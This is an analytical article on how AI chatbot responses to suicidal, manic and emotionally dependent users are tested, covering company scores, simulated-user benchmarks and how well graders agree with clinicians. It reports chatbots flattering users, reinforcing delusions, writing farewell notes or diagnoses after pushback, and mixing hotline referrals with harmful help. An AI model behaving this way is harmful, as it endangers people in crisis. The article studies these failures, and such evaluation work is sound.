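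Scores for the same model differed more between documents in 2026. In May, OpenAI reported a score of 0.982 for GPT-5.5 Instant on a self-harm test that combines text and images. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the next default models, reported 0.868 for the same model, raising its apparent failure rate from about 2% to 13%. The test probably became harder or the grader stricter, because the score of an older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, fell by a similar amount, from 0.993 to 0.871.

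OpenAI now warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from earlier reports with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. It reruns a few older models in each new report so that readers can make fair comparisons within a table. Linking tables through models that appear in both may be unreliable, because it assumes that the difference between two models stays about the same when the test changes. The scores on self-harm intent show that it may not.

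### Why hard cases say little about ordinary use

OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average use, so GPT-5's score of 0.273 doesn't mean that it mishandled almost three-quarters of its conversations with people showing signs of psychosis or mania. The error rate in testing can differ greatly from the rate in average use.

Suppose that 100,000 conversations show signs of mania and an old model gives a bad reply in 1,000 of them, a failure rate of 1%. If the developer builds a test entirely from those 1,000 failures, the old model will score close to zero. A new model replies well in 900 of those conversations but fails in 300 others that the old model handled well. It scores 90% on the test, but failures in real use fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400.

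The method can also make a new model look better when nothing has improved. If the new model also fails 1,000 times, but only 400 of those failures are in the same conversations as the old model's, it would score 60% on the test and look much better than the old model. The test doesn't include the conversations where its other 600 failures occur.

OpenAI built its tests around cases that its "existing models" handled badly, which may have put the August version at a disadvantage. That probably doesn't explain most of the October version's gain on mental health. If a model could score highly just by failing on different cases from the August version, GPT-5 Thinking should have done so too, but it scored 0.466. This argument is weaker if OpenAI also chose cases that GPT-5 Thinking had failed. The addendum doesn't say which models' failures OpenAI used, how many conversations each test contained,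 or whether the October version was trained on similar conversations.

Hard cases are still the right material for this kind of test. If a model fails once in a thousand conversations, a random sample of 500 would often contain no failures, so the developer would not learn what to fix.

### Self-harm scores in 2026

By May 2026, OpenAI's tables for prepared conversations no longer had rows for adults' mental health and emotional reliance. The company reported results for those areas from tests with simulated users, which it said had been particularly useful where earlier tests had reached saturation. A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show which model is better. If the emotional reliance test had 200 conversations, the October model's score of 0.986 would mean about three failures, so even a perfect successor would have only about three fewer.

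OpenAI created the Production Benchmarks because models had begun to do too well on its older "Standard" evaluations for those tests to remain useful. Each time a test is replaced, new scores can again show differences between models, but they can't be compared directly with the old ones to track progress.

Self-harm stayed in the tables for prepared conversations, now as a single row. In the May report, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.836 and GPT-5.2 Instant rose to 0.936, but GPT-5.3 Instant fell back to 0.884 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The August report continues from there, with new scores for the two models that appear in both:

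| Model | Self-harm score, August 2026 report |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.932 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's failures on this test fell by about 60% between its release and the June update. The change to GPT-5.6 Sol in August made no significant difference. In conversations with simulated users, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly worse on self-harm than the June update. A new model can apparently match the previous one on prepared conversations and still be less reliable over a whole exchange.

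OpenAI ran these tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way. The scores therefore apply to the quick replies a typical user would get, and replies at higher settings might score better or worse.

The August report also introduced separate tests for users under 18, with stricter rules in areas such as emotional reliance and eating disorders. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm, 0.921 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders. The conversations and rules differ from those in the adult tests, so the self-harm score doesn't show that ChatGPT handles self-harm better with teenagers than with adults. The eating disorder score was 17 points higher than that of the GPT-5.5 Instant June update. Yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions on the teenage tests, which suggests that the eating disorder test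 contains few conversations.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. It also reports that Astra improved in all six areas of the teenage tests, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, performed about as well as their predecessors on the challenging prompts.

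Astra also improved significantly on a newer set of self-harm and violence conversations, in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. They are a harder test than an obvious request, and closer to how a suicidal person may talk. OpenAI runs them with and without "safety context", a safeguard that gathers warning signs from a user's other conversations. Comparing the results helps to separate what the model can detect by itself from what the safeguard adds.

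### Anthropic's single messages

In the simplest test, Anthropic writes artificial messages about suicide and self-harm and gives each one to Claude with no earlier messages or system prompt, so that the reply reflects the model's own tendencies.

The messages range from benign to ambiguous to clearly dangerous, and the right reply depends on the level. Refusing to answer a benign question would be a failure, but if someone clearly in danger asks for harmful information, the model should offer support and withhold the information. Scoring each level separately is useful because a model that answers the benign messages perfectly and mishandles the dangerous ones could still have a good average.

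Claude models now score so highly on messages suggesting risk that the test is nearly saturated. Fable 5 had a near-perfect score but still failed many longer conversations, so such a result is best treated as a minimum requirement. There would be little point in giving the harder tests to a model that failed this one.

Newer Claude models don't always do better on single messages. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer tests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to single requests, but that its answers about reducing the harm from risky behaviour were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. These findings cover all the kinds of harmful requests that Anthropic tests, so they don't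 show that Mythos 5.1 became worse at replying to suicidal users in particular.

### Taking over a conversation that has gone wrong

Anthropic also has a newer Claude model take over a real conversation that an older one handled badly. OpenAI's prepared conversations similarly include bad replies from past models. Both tests are difficult because a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. If the earlier replies supported the user's belief that their family was plotting against them, the new model has to contradict what look like its own earlier replies.

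The test roughly measures how well a model corrects itself, not how often a new model would get into such a conversation. A model that would have questioned the belief at the start can still fail to recover after forty messages of agreement, so a model with a low score may still behave well in most new chats.

The situation is realistic, though, because people may return to old conversations after a company replaces a model. Someone who spent months discussing a delusion with an agreeable chatbot could reopen the same chat the day after an update, and the new model would continue from all of the old one's replies. Long conversations with a single model can cause the same problem, since a poor reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next.

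This test can reveal faults like Opus 4.5's difficulty in changing course, which is probably a side effect of training it to push back less. A test that starts a new conversation for every user would probably have missed it, because there would be no earlier flattery to resist.

Even a reply that passes may be hard on the user. If a chatbot praises the business idea all night and then suddenly advises sleep and a talk with a doctor, the person may feel that it has turned against them. The model could instead acknowledge that its earlier replies were too enthusiastic and explain the reasons for concern, which would be more honest and perhaps easier to accept. A grader that checks only for disallowed content would give both replies the same score.

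## Testing whole conversations with simulated users

A test with a prepared conversation ends at the chatbot's reply, so it doesn't show how the chatbot handles the user's response. If a chatbot advises someone with a grand business idea to sleep before touching their savings, they may agree, or say the chatbot sounds just like their family and keep planning. To see what the chatbot does next, developers and researchers have a second language model play the user and adapt each message to the chatbot's last reply.

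### What a fixed conversation can miss

A user's next message depends on how the chatbot replies, but a test with fixed messages would send every chatbot the same one. Suppose a user hints that they are a burden to everyone. If the chatbot asks directly whether they are thinking of suicide, they may admit to having a plan. If it offers sympathy and a breathing exercise, they may change the subject. Asking directly is better, but it leaves the chatbot with a harder conversation to handle.

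*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes the SIM-VAIL study, which ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with problems such as depression, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Risk tended to accumulate over several replies, even though the conversations lasted at most ten turns. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania.

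*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply can be safe by itself but harmful if the chatbot gives it many times. A helpline number is useful the first time, but a user who gets it a sixth time may conclude that nothing they say makes any difference.

When a user keeps rejecting its advice, a model may also make small concessions that keep the conversation pleasant, and an hour later it might be helping to draft the investment plan.

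### How researchers simulate a person in distress

The usual procedure starts with a persona, a description of the person that the model simulating the user should play. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Its personas specify a user's age, gender and money worries, along with clinical details such as isolation, recent triggers and how readily the person talks about suicidal thoughts. They also set a level of suicide risk, which the chatbot has to work out from the conversation. Of the 100 personas, 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none.

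The simulator then writes one message at a time, and its messages can be unrealistic. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) report that early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at once, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. One version also disclosed its problems too readily. A chatbot could pass a test with such a user and still miss someone who types only "idk, just tired".

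*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controls the course of the conversation more tightly. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later and events that must happen at certain points. For instance, the adult the chatbot suggests contacting may turn out to be unreachable. The simulator adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies but follows the events set out in the scenario.

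SAFE-Teen also copies a conversation at a chosen point and continues each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting a limit the chatbot has set or pushing back against it. Because everything before the split is identical, Mock and colleagues can measure how much the teenager's response changes the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions and used them to run 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

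Other teams drew more on real use. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, created 157 simulated users and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic.

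Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 documented cases of harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They noted what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed, then generated 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. The user's messages follow clinical models of how each condition progresses. The researchers apparently wrote these messages in advance, so the user gets worse even if the chatbot replies well, and the test falls between a prepared conversation and a fully simulated one.

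*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general assistants using six personas, from teenagers to an elderly person. Each persona appears at two stages, thinking about suicide and explicitly planning it. The researchers ran 960 conversations through the products' public interfaces.

A test also needs a stopping rule. VERA-MH ends a conversation after 30 turns, or earlier if the simulated user decides the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many of its simulated users left in apparent frustration. This is realistic, but it can make an unhelpful chatbot look safer than it is, because a conversation that ends after three cold replies leaves less time for a serious mistake. Liao and colleagues avoided this by running every conversation for 20 turns, after pilot tests in which most conversations had converged by about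 the fifteenth.

Finally, another language model acts as judge. The table shows how differently the five larger studies use it.

| Study | Simulated users | Length of conversation | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH (Belli and colleagues) | 100 personas | Up to 30 turns | Five aspects of the whole conversation |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | Teenagers in 983 versions of 106 scenarios | Up to 20 exchanges | The criteria that apply, out of 22 |
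| Companion-app study (Liao and colleagues) | Six personas, each at two stages | 20 turns | Harmful and protective behaviour in each reply |
| Real-case simulations (Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) | 2,160 scenarios | About 18 turns on average | Each reply, without the earlier messages |
| Transluce | 157 users | About 20 messages on average | 14 kinds of behaviour |

### Counting messages or counting conversations

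OpenAI calls its own simulations dynamic tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company introduced them shortly before launching GPT-5.3 Instant. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, which means that they try to draw out a bad reply. In May 2026 OpenAI published these scores for four Instant models:

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
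|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.999 |

On mental health the dynamic test is already almost saturated, since the last three models made hardly any mistakes that the grader recognised.

The self-harm scores are more concerning. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, which is fair for scores of 0.913 and 0.924. But GPT-5.5 Instant failed in 8.7% of replies, more than three times GPT-5.2 Instant's rate of 2.4%. A company that compares each model only with the one before can miss a decline that happens over two releases. GPT-5.2 Instant also scored higher than both its successors in the prepared conversations, so the decline probably wasn't a quirk of the simulated users. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model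 from March, did better than earlier models in all three areas.

Each of these scores is the share of graded replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. In a prepared conversation, OpenAI's grader checks only the final reply, while in a dynamic test it checks every reply the model writes. GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.913 therefore means that 8.7% of its replies broke the self-harm policy, but readers could easily mistake it for the share of conversations that went well.

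If every reply had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of conversations with no failure would be the score multiplied by itself once for each reply. For a conversation with 20 replies:

0.913²⁰ ≈ 0.16

Only about 16% of conversations would be free of failures. For GPT-5.2 Instant, which scored 0.976, about 62% would be. A six-point difference in per-message scores would become a 46-point difference in the share of conversations without failures.

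In practice, failures tend to cluster. A model that has misread one user will often misread them again, while another user may never mention anything difficult. Suppose 174 replies break the rules in a test of 100 conversations with 20 replies each, giving a score of 0.913. The score would be the same whether those failures were packed into nine conversations, leaving the other 91 clean, or spread evenly, so that every conversation contained at least one.

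Liao and colleagues' results show how strong the clustering can be. Their judge marked harmful behaviours with red flags and found an average of 1.4 per conversation for Claude Sonnet 5. If the flags had fallen at random, about 75% of its conversations would have had at least one and fewer than 2% would have had five or more, but the actual figures were 47% and 10%. GPT-5.5 had more flags but a similar pattern. Some of the clustering occurs because one reply can receive several flags. Even so, the true share of clean conversations in OpenAI's test is probably well above 16%. OpenAI could calculate that share from the grades it already has.

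Clustering also makes small changes hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 Instant's failures on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of replies, but OpenAI found the change was not statistically significant. If most of the failures came from a few conversations, a few simulated users could account for the whole increase.

An older claim has the same ambiguity. In its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained more than 95% reliability in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong, but it didn't define reliability. If it meant that 95% of conversations had no serious failure, that would be a good result for such difficult cases. If it meant 95% of replies, as few as 36% of 20-reply conversations might have no serious failure.

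Anthropic measures the percentage of conversations in which a model responds appropriately. In its December 2025 post on user well-being, it reported 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1 in its multi-turn scenarios on suicide and self-harm. Its June 2026 system card reported pass rates for Fable 5 of 58% without a system prompt and 96% with the one used on Claude.ai. Anthropic may have changed the test between the two reports, so the scores don't form a reliable trend.

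Anthropic's 58% can't be compared with GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3% either, though it looks far worse. If Fable 5 wrote ten replies per conversation and its failures were independent, a 58% pass rate would mean that about 95% of its replies were acceptable.

Scoring only by message hides how many users met a failure, and scoring only by conversation treats one bad reply the same as fifteen. Liao and colleagues report both the share of conversations with any red flag and the share with at least five, which gives a much better idea of what a user might experience.

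### Noticing the danger and still getting it wrong

A chatbot can fail a suicidal user by missing the danger, by noticing it but not asking about it, or by asking and then giving harmful help. VERA-MH's judge separately assesses whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, confirms it with clear questions, guides the user to human care, stays supportive and keeps within the limits of an AI. For each aspect, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, starting with the most serious failures, and stops at the first failure it finds. This helps developers see what to fix. Clinicians have checked the judge's ratings against their own.

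In the first trials, in October 2025, the judge rated Claude Opus's risk detection as best practice in 85.7% of conversations. The judge rated how the model questioned the user about that risk as neutral or a missed opportunity in 34.3%. GPT-5 received the most top ratings of the three models tested, and all three rarely did anything actively damaging.

These early results can't be used to rank the chatbots because different models played the simulated users. GPT-5 talked to a user played by GPT-5, Claude Opus to one played by Claude Opus, and Claude Sonnet to one played by GPT-4. A more talkative simulated user would have made the test easier for the chatbot talking to it. The full version from May 2026 tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and deliberately gives each model a profile of ratings instead of a single score.

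In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed to respond properly to teenagers' indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these came up. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, the chatbots failed to check for suicidal intent and injury in close to 75% of cases.

Part of this may be a disagreement about what a good reply contains. OpenAI's published samples don't ask directly about suicide, so a chatbot trained to write replies like them could comply with OpenAI's policy and still fail SAFE-Teen's criterion.

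Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots had saved before replying. When the reasoning showed no sign that the chatbot had noticed the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When the chatbot had noticed the risk but hadn't planned every necessary step, 58% failed. When it had noticed the risk and planned every step, 14% failed. In a few cases the chatbot recognised the risk and deliberately skipped a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. The cases where chatbots noticed the risk may have been easier, and saved reasoning can be incomplete. But the figures suggest that training a model to spot danger won't help much unless it also learns what to do next.

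Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models directed users to human support much more often than older ones did. The remaining problems often arose when the chatbot treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models would still help with a farewell note to loved ones, or with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

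A chatbot may give harmful help while also expressing concern. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same response: the chatbot suggested seeking support, then provided the material the user had asked for. Older systems were more likely to provide the material without expressing concern. But if someone asks for a goodbye letter to their sister, adding a hotline number above the finished letter is a small improvement. A judge that only looks for a referral would pass the reply, so the test needs a separate check for harmful help.

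Liao and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a user's risk and still respond unsafely. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five red flags.

### When the user pushes back or gets worse

SAFE-Teen provides the clearest evidence that chatbots fail more often under pressure. It used copies of conversations that were identical until the teenager either accepted a limit or pushed back against it. When the teenager pushed back, failure rates rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis, 11.9 on substance misuse and 9.7 on medication advice. These increases affected more than 80% of the chatbots. Because the conversations were the same up to that response, the pressure is the most likely cause.

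A teenager may push back without meaning any harm, because they are frightened, want a name for what they are feeling and have nobody else to ask. If a chatbot first says it can't diagnose them and then does so three messages later, they may be more certain of the diagnosis than if it had answered directly, because it now looks like something the chatbot had been holding back.

Some chatbots do better as the danger becomes more obvious. In Liao and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least five red flags fell from 23% when the user was thinking about suicide to 10% when the user was planning it. This is reassuring about the most urgent cases, but GPT-5.5 did worse at the less explicit stage, when a good response has the best chance of preventing a plan.

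Grok 4.3 got worse, with the share rising from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 red flags per conversation. At the planning stage, 71% of companion-app conversations contained at least one of the three most alarming behaviours: glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the user closer to acting, and giving harmful instructions. Liao and colleagues caution that their judge may react more strongly to explicit messages, which could exaggerate the change. This would not explain why GPT-5.5 improved.

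In the simulations based on real cases, the judge classified 37% of graded replies as making further harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as having little effect. For some models, the share making harm more likely exceeded 70% in particular high-risk situations. The researchers tested GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale, a model people often use for role-play, so the overall percentages combine results from very different products.

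The design may also have made the results look worse. The simulated user's messages follow a script, so the user can't calm down after a good reply, and the chatbot has to deal with every stage of the decline. The judge saw a description of the scenario but none of the earlier messages, so it might have marked down a brief "I'm still here, take your time" that made sense after a request for emergency help, or approved a helpline number that the user had already rejected five times. The study is better evidence of the kinds of failure that can occur than of how often they occur.

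### Models, instructions and finished products

Most of these tests access a model directly through a developer interface, while ordinary users talk to an app that adds its own instructions and safeguards. Mock and colleagues measured the effect of added instructions by giving every chatbot the same system prompt, which they based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s. The prompt described the user as aged 13 to 17 and included instructions to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

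With the prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. Without it, the rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The prompt worked best on behaviour it explicitly mentioned. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many replies improved only enough to earn partial credit. The failure rate on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction to notice what the user leaves unsaid is much harder for a model to follow than an instruction not to encourage dependence.

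The consumer chatbots that Transluce studied displayed banners with crisis resources, but otherwise they weren't generally safer than the same models accessed through the developer interface. Fable 5 did much better with the Claude.ai prompt, but Anthropic had aimed that prompt at faults it had already found in this kind of test, while Transluce looked at several companies' products and a wider range of behaviour. A company's instructions can help a great deal with the known faults they target, but may do little about others.

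Liao and colleagues tested only finished products, including three Character.AI characters called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five red flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
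| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did even worse than the hostile bully. People in distress may well choose a character called a therapist, and they may trust it more. The companion apps listened without judgement, though less often than the general assistants. Their crisis referral rate was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the assistants.

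The study can't separate the effects of the underlying model, its training and the app's instructions. Grok 4.3 is a general assistant and did about as badly as the companion apps, so the type of product doesn't fully explain the results. The personas also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which some models may have understood better than others.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

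Failure rates range from well under 1% to above 90%, depending on the study and the model. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers count. SAFE-Teen counts a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot fails it in any version of that scenario, which partly explains its 43.3% failure rate. When Mock and colleagues looked at versions separately in one set of comparisons, the failure rates without the prompt were between 20% and 24%.

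The definition of harm also varies. OpenAI's grader checks for violations of OpenAI's own policy. Liao and colleagues count red flags, such as minimising the user's distress or validating harmful beliefs, even when the same reply also offers good support. By that measure, 48% of GPT-5.5's conversations contained something harmful. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, 8.7% of messages, is compatible with this because a model that fails in few messages can still fail at least once in many conversations.

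The results for psychosis and mania are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's recent models get almost perfect mental health scores on its dynamic test. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A score of 0.999 per message would mean failures in about 2% of 20-reply conversations, which matches the lowest rate Transluce found. Stricter definitions, harder simulated users or real differences between companies' models could explain the higher rates.

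The large improvement since GPT-4o is more convincing than any single rate, because Transluce tested old and new models with the same simulated users. The comparison is still imperfect because the oldest models were no longer available in consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through the developer interface, without whatever safeguards app users had at the time.

These rates don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of its users as difficult edge cases and OpenAI's are adversarial. The tests are also far shorter than some real conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a homicide case in which a chatbot validated the user's plans across more than 5,000 messages, while VERA-MH stops after 30 turns and treats each conversation as the user's first. A model could pass every such test and still fail someone whose warning signs are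 spread over separate chats.

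## Checking graders and simulated users against clinicians

When a chatbot fails a test with a simulated suicidal user, the chatbot may have responded badly, the grader may have misjudged the response, or the simulated user may have behaved unrealistically. To tell these apart, researchers compare the grader's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts and ask clinicians whether the simulated users are believable. The comparison is only useful if the clinicians broadly agree with one another.

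### What OpenAI's clinicians found

For the October 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress. OpenAI reported that they judged the new GPT-5's replies undesirable less often than GPT-4o's. The table compares that reduction with the drop in failures on OpenAI's automated tests between the August and October versions of GPT-5, calculated from their compliance scores.

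| Area | Replies reviewed | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated grader: fewer failures than August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 94% |

The clinicians saw an improvement in every area, but for psychosis and reliance it was less than half as large as the improvement in the automated evaluation. The different baselines make this gap harder to explain. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger gain.

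The automated tests may have exaggerated the gain because OpenAI built them around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The clinicians may also have objected to replies that OpenAI's taxonomies allow. OpenAI could check by having the grader and the clinicians judge the same replies, but it published no such comparison with the October figures. It had made one for HealthBench, its general health test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

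### Agreement beyond chance

OpenAI's experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Suppose two experts agree on 74% of replies and each approves 60% of them. If they gave their verdicts at random at that rate, they would both approve 36% of replies (0.6 × 0.6) and both reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

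κ = (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the experts approve replies. If each expert approved 80% of them, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19. OpenAI described its experts' reliability as fair but didn't publish their approval rates, so readers can't calculate the actual kappa.

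The disagreement also affects how to read the automated score of 97% on emotional reliance. When two experts disagree about a reply, one of them has rejected it. If they disagree on 26% of replies, at least 13% of their verdicts are rejections, so the average expert approves at most 87%. The experts also rated replies from older models, so they may have approved more of the new model's. Even so, the 97% measures only how often one grader found replies compliant with OpenAI's rules, and a clinician might approve fewer.

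The score can still help compare models, because a grader that applies the same rules every time may detect a real change even when experts disagree about the rules. But when a model's score rises from 95% to 97%, clinicians may well disagree about whether the replies that now pass are any better.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

More training doesn't necessarily make experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, using five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

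They disagreed more about replies on suicide, self-harm and hallucinations than about replies on attention-deficit disorder. This is worrying for safety tests, because a clear standard matters most for the first three topics.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. Another worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and never try again. The third emphasised users' cultural and social circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. That psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries, including nearly all of those the first psychiatrist had given a 4.

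If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, which neither thinks is right. A developer who trains a reward model on such averages would teach it a standard that no clinician holds. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the data. A developer could also openly choose one standard and tell graders to apply it, for example on whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI.

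### The VERA-MH validation

Clinicians agreed far more in the validation of VERA-MH, the open-source test of responses to suicide risk. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, generated 90 conversations from ten personas. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each served as the chatbot in 30 of them. Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the conversations, three per conversation, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

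For each of VERA-MH's five aspects of safety, the clinicians chose one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two raters. They considered an alpha of 0.70 reliable.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
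| GPT-4o as grader with the clinicians' majority verdict | 0.81 |
| Three other graders with the majority verdict | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four graders with each other | 0.78 |
| The same grader over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

Jafari's psychiatrists scored about 0.15 on the same measure, most likely because VERA-MH's questions are narrower. Raters can usually agree on whether a chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicide, whatever they think of its tone. The VERA-MH clinicians also trained together, received feedback between rounds and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may share habits that clinicians elsewhere don't. The researchers are Spring Health employees who hold equity in the company, and they acknowledge that outside clinicians might agree less.

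In 27.5% of disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm." The scoring rules contribute to these gaps because a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

The overall agreement also doesn't show how often graders make the most serious mistake, which is missing a high potential for harm. When most clinicians saw such potential, the four graders caught it 77% to 85% of the time, so they missed roughly one case in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians, with an alpha of 0.82, but it missed more of these cases than any other grader. GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower alpha of 0.78 and missed the fewest. The study is too small to rank the two reliably, but a developer who wants to catch harmful replies shouldn't choose a grader by its alpha alone.

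The test has changed since the validation study and now has 100 personas, yet Belli and colleagues still cite that study's agreement figures as grounds for trusting the grader. The figures are encouraging, but Bentley and colleagues themselves say that updated versions need outside validation.

### Are the simulated users believable?

The VERA-MH clinicians were less impressed by the simulated users. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the realism of the users' presentation of their problems 3.4 on average, and the realism of their communication 2.9. Some clinicians said the users repeated themselves. The developers have since given the users a memory of what they have said, which seems to help.

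The simulated users' willingness to talk about suicide was a bigger problem. The researchers had told each one to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot. The clinicians' impression matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three levels. Most mismatches were off by one level, some too high and some too low.

This matters because danger is hardest for a chatbot to notice when the user is guarded. The graders also seemed to agree with clinicians more when the user spoke openly and the danger was imminent, although those groups were small. The simulated users and the graders may therefore both be least reliable for people whose risk is easiest to miss.

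The level of suicide risk came across better, with 72% of clinicians' ratings matching the instructions. When the ratings didn't match, clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the researchers intended. So a chatbot that seems to underreact to a "high-risk" user might have been responding sensibly to what the user wrote.

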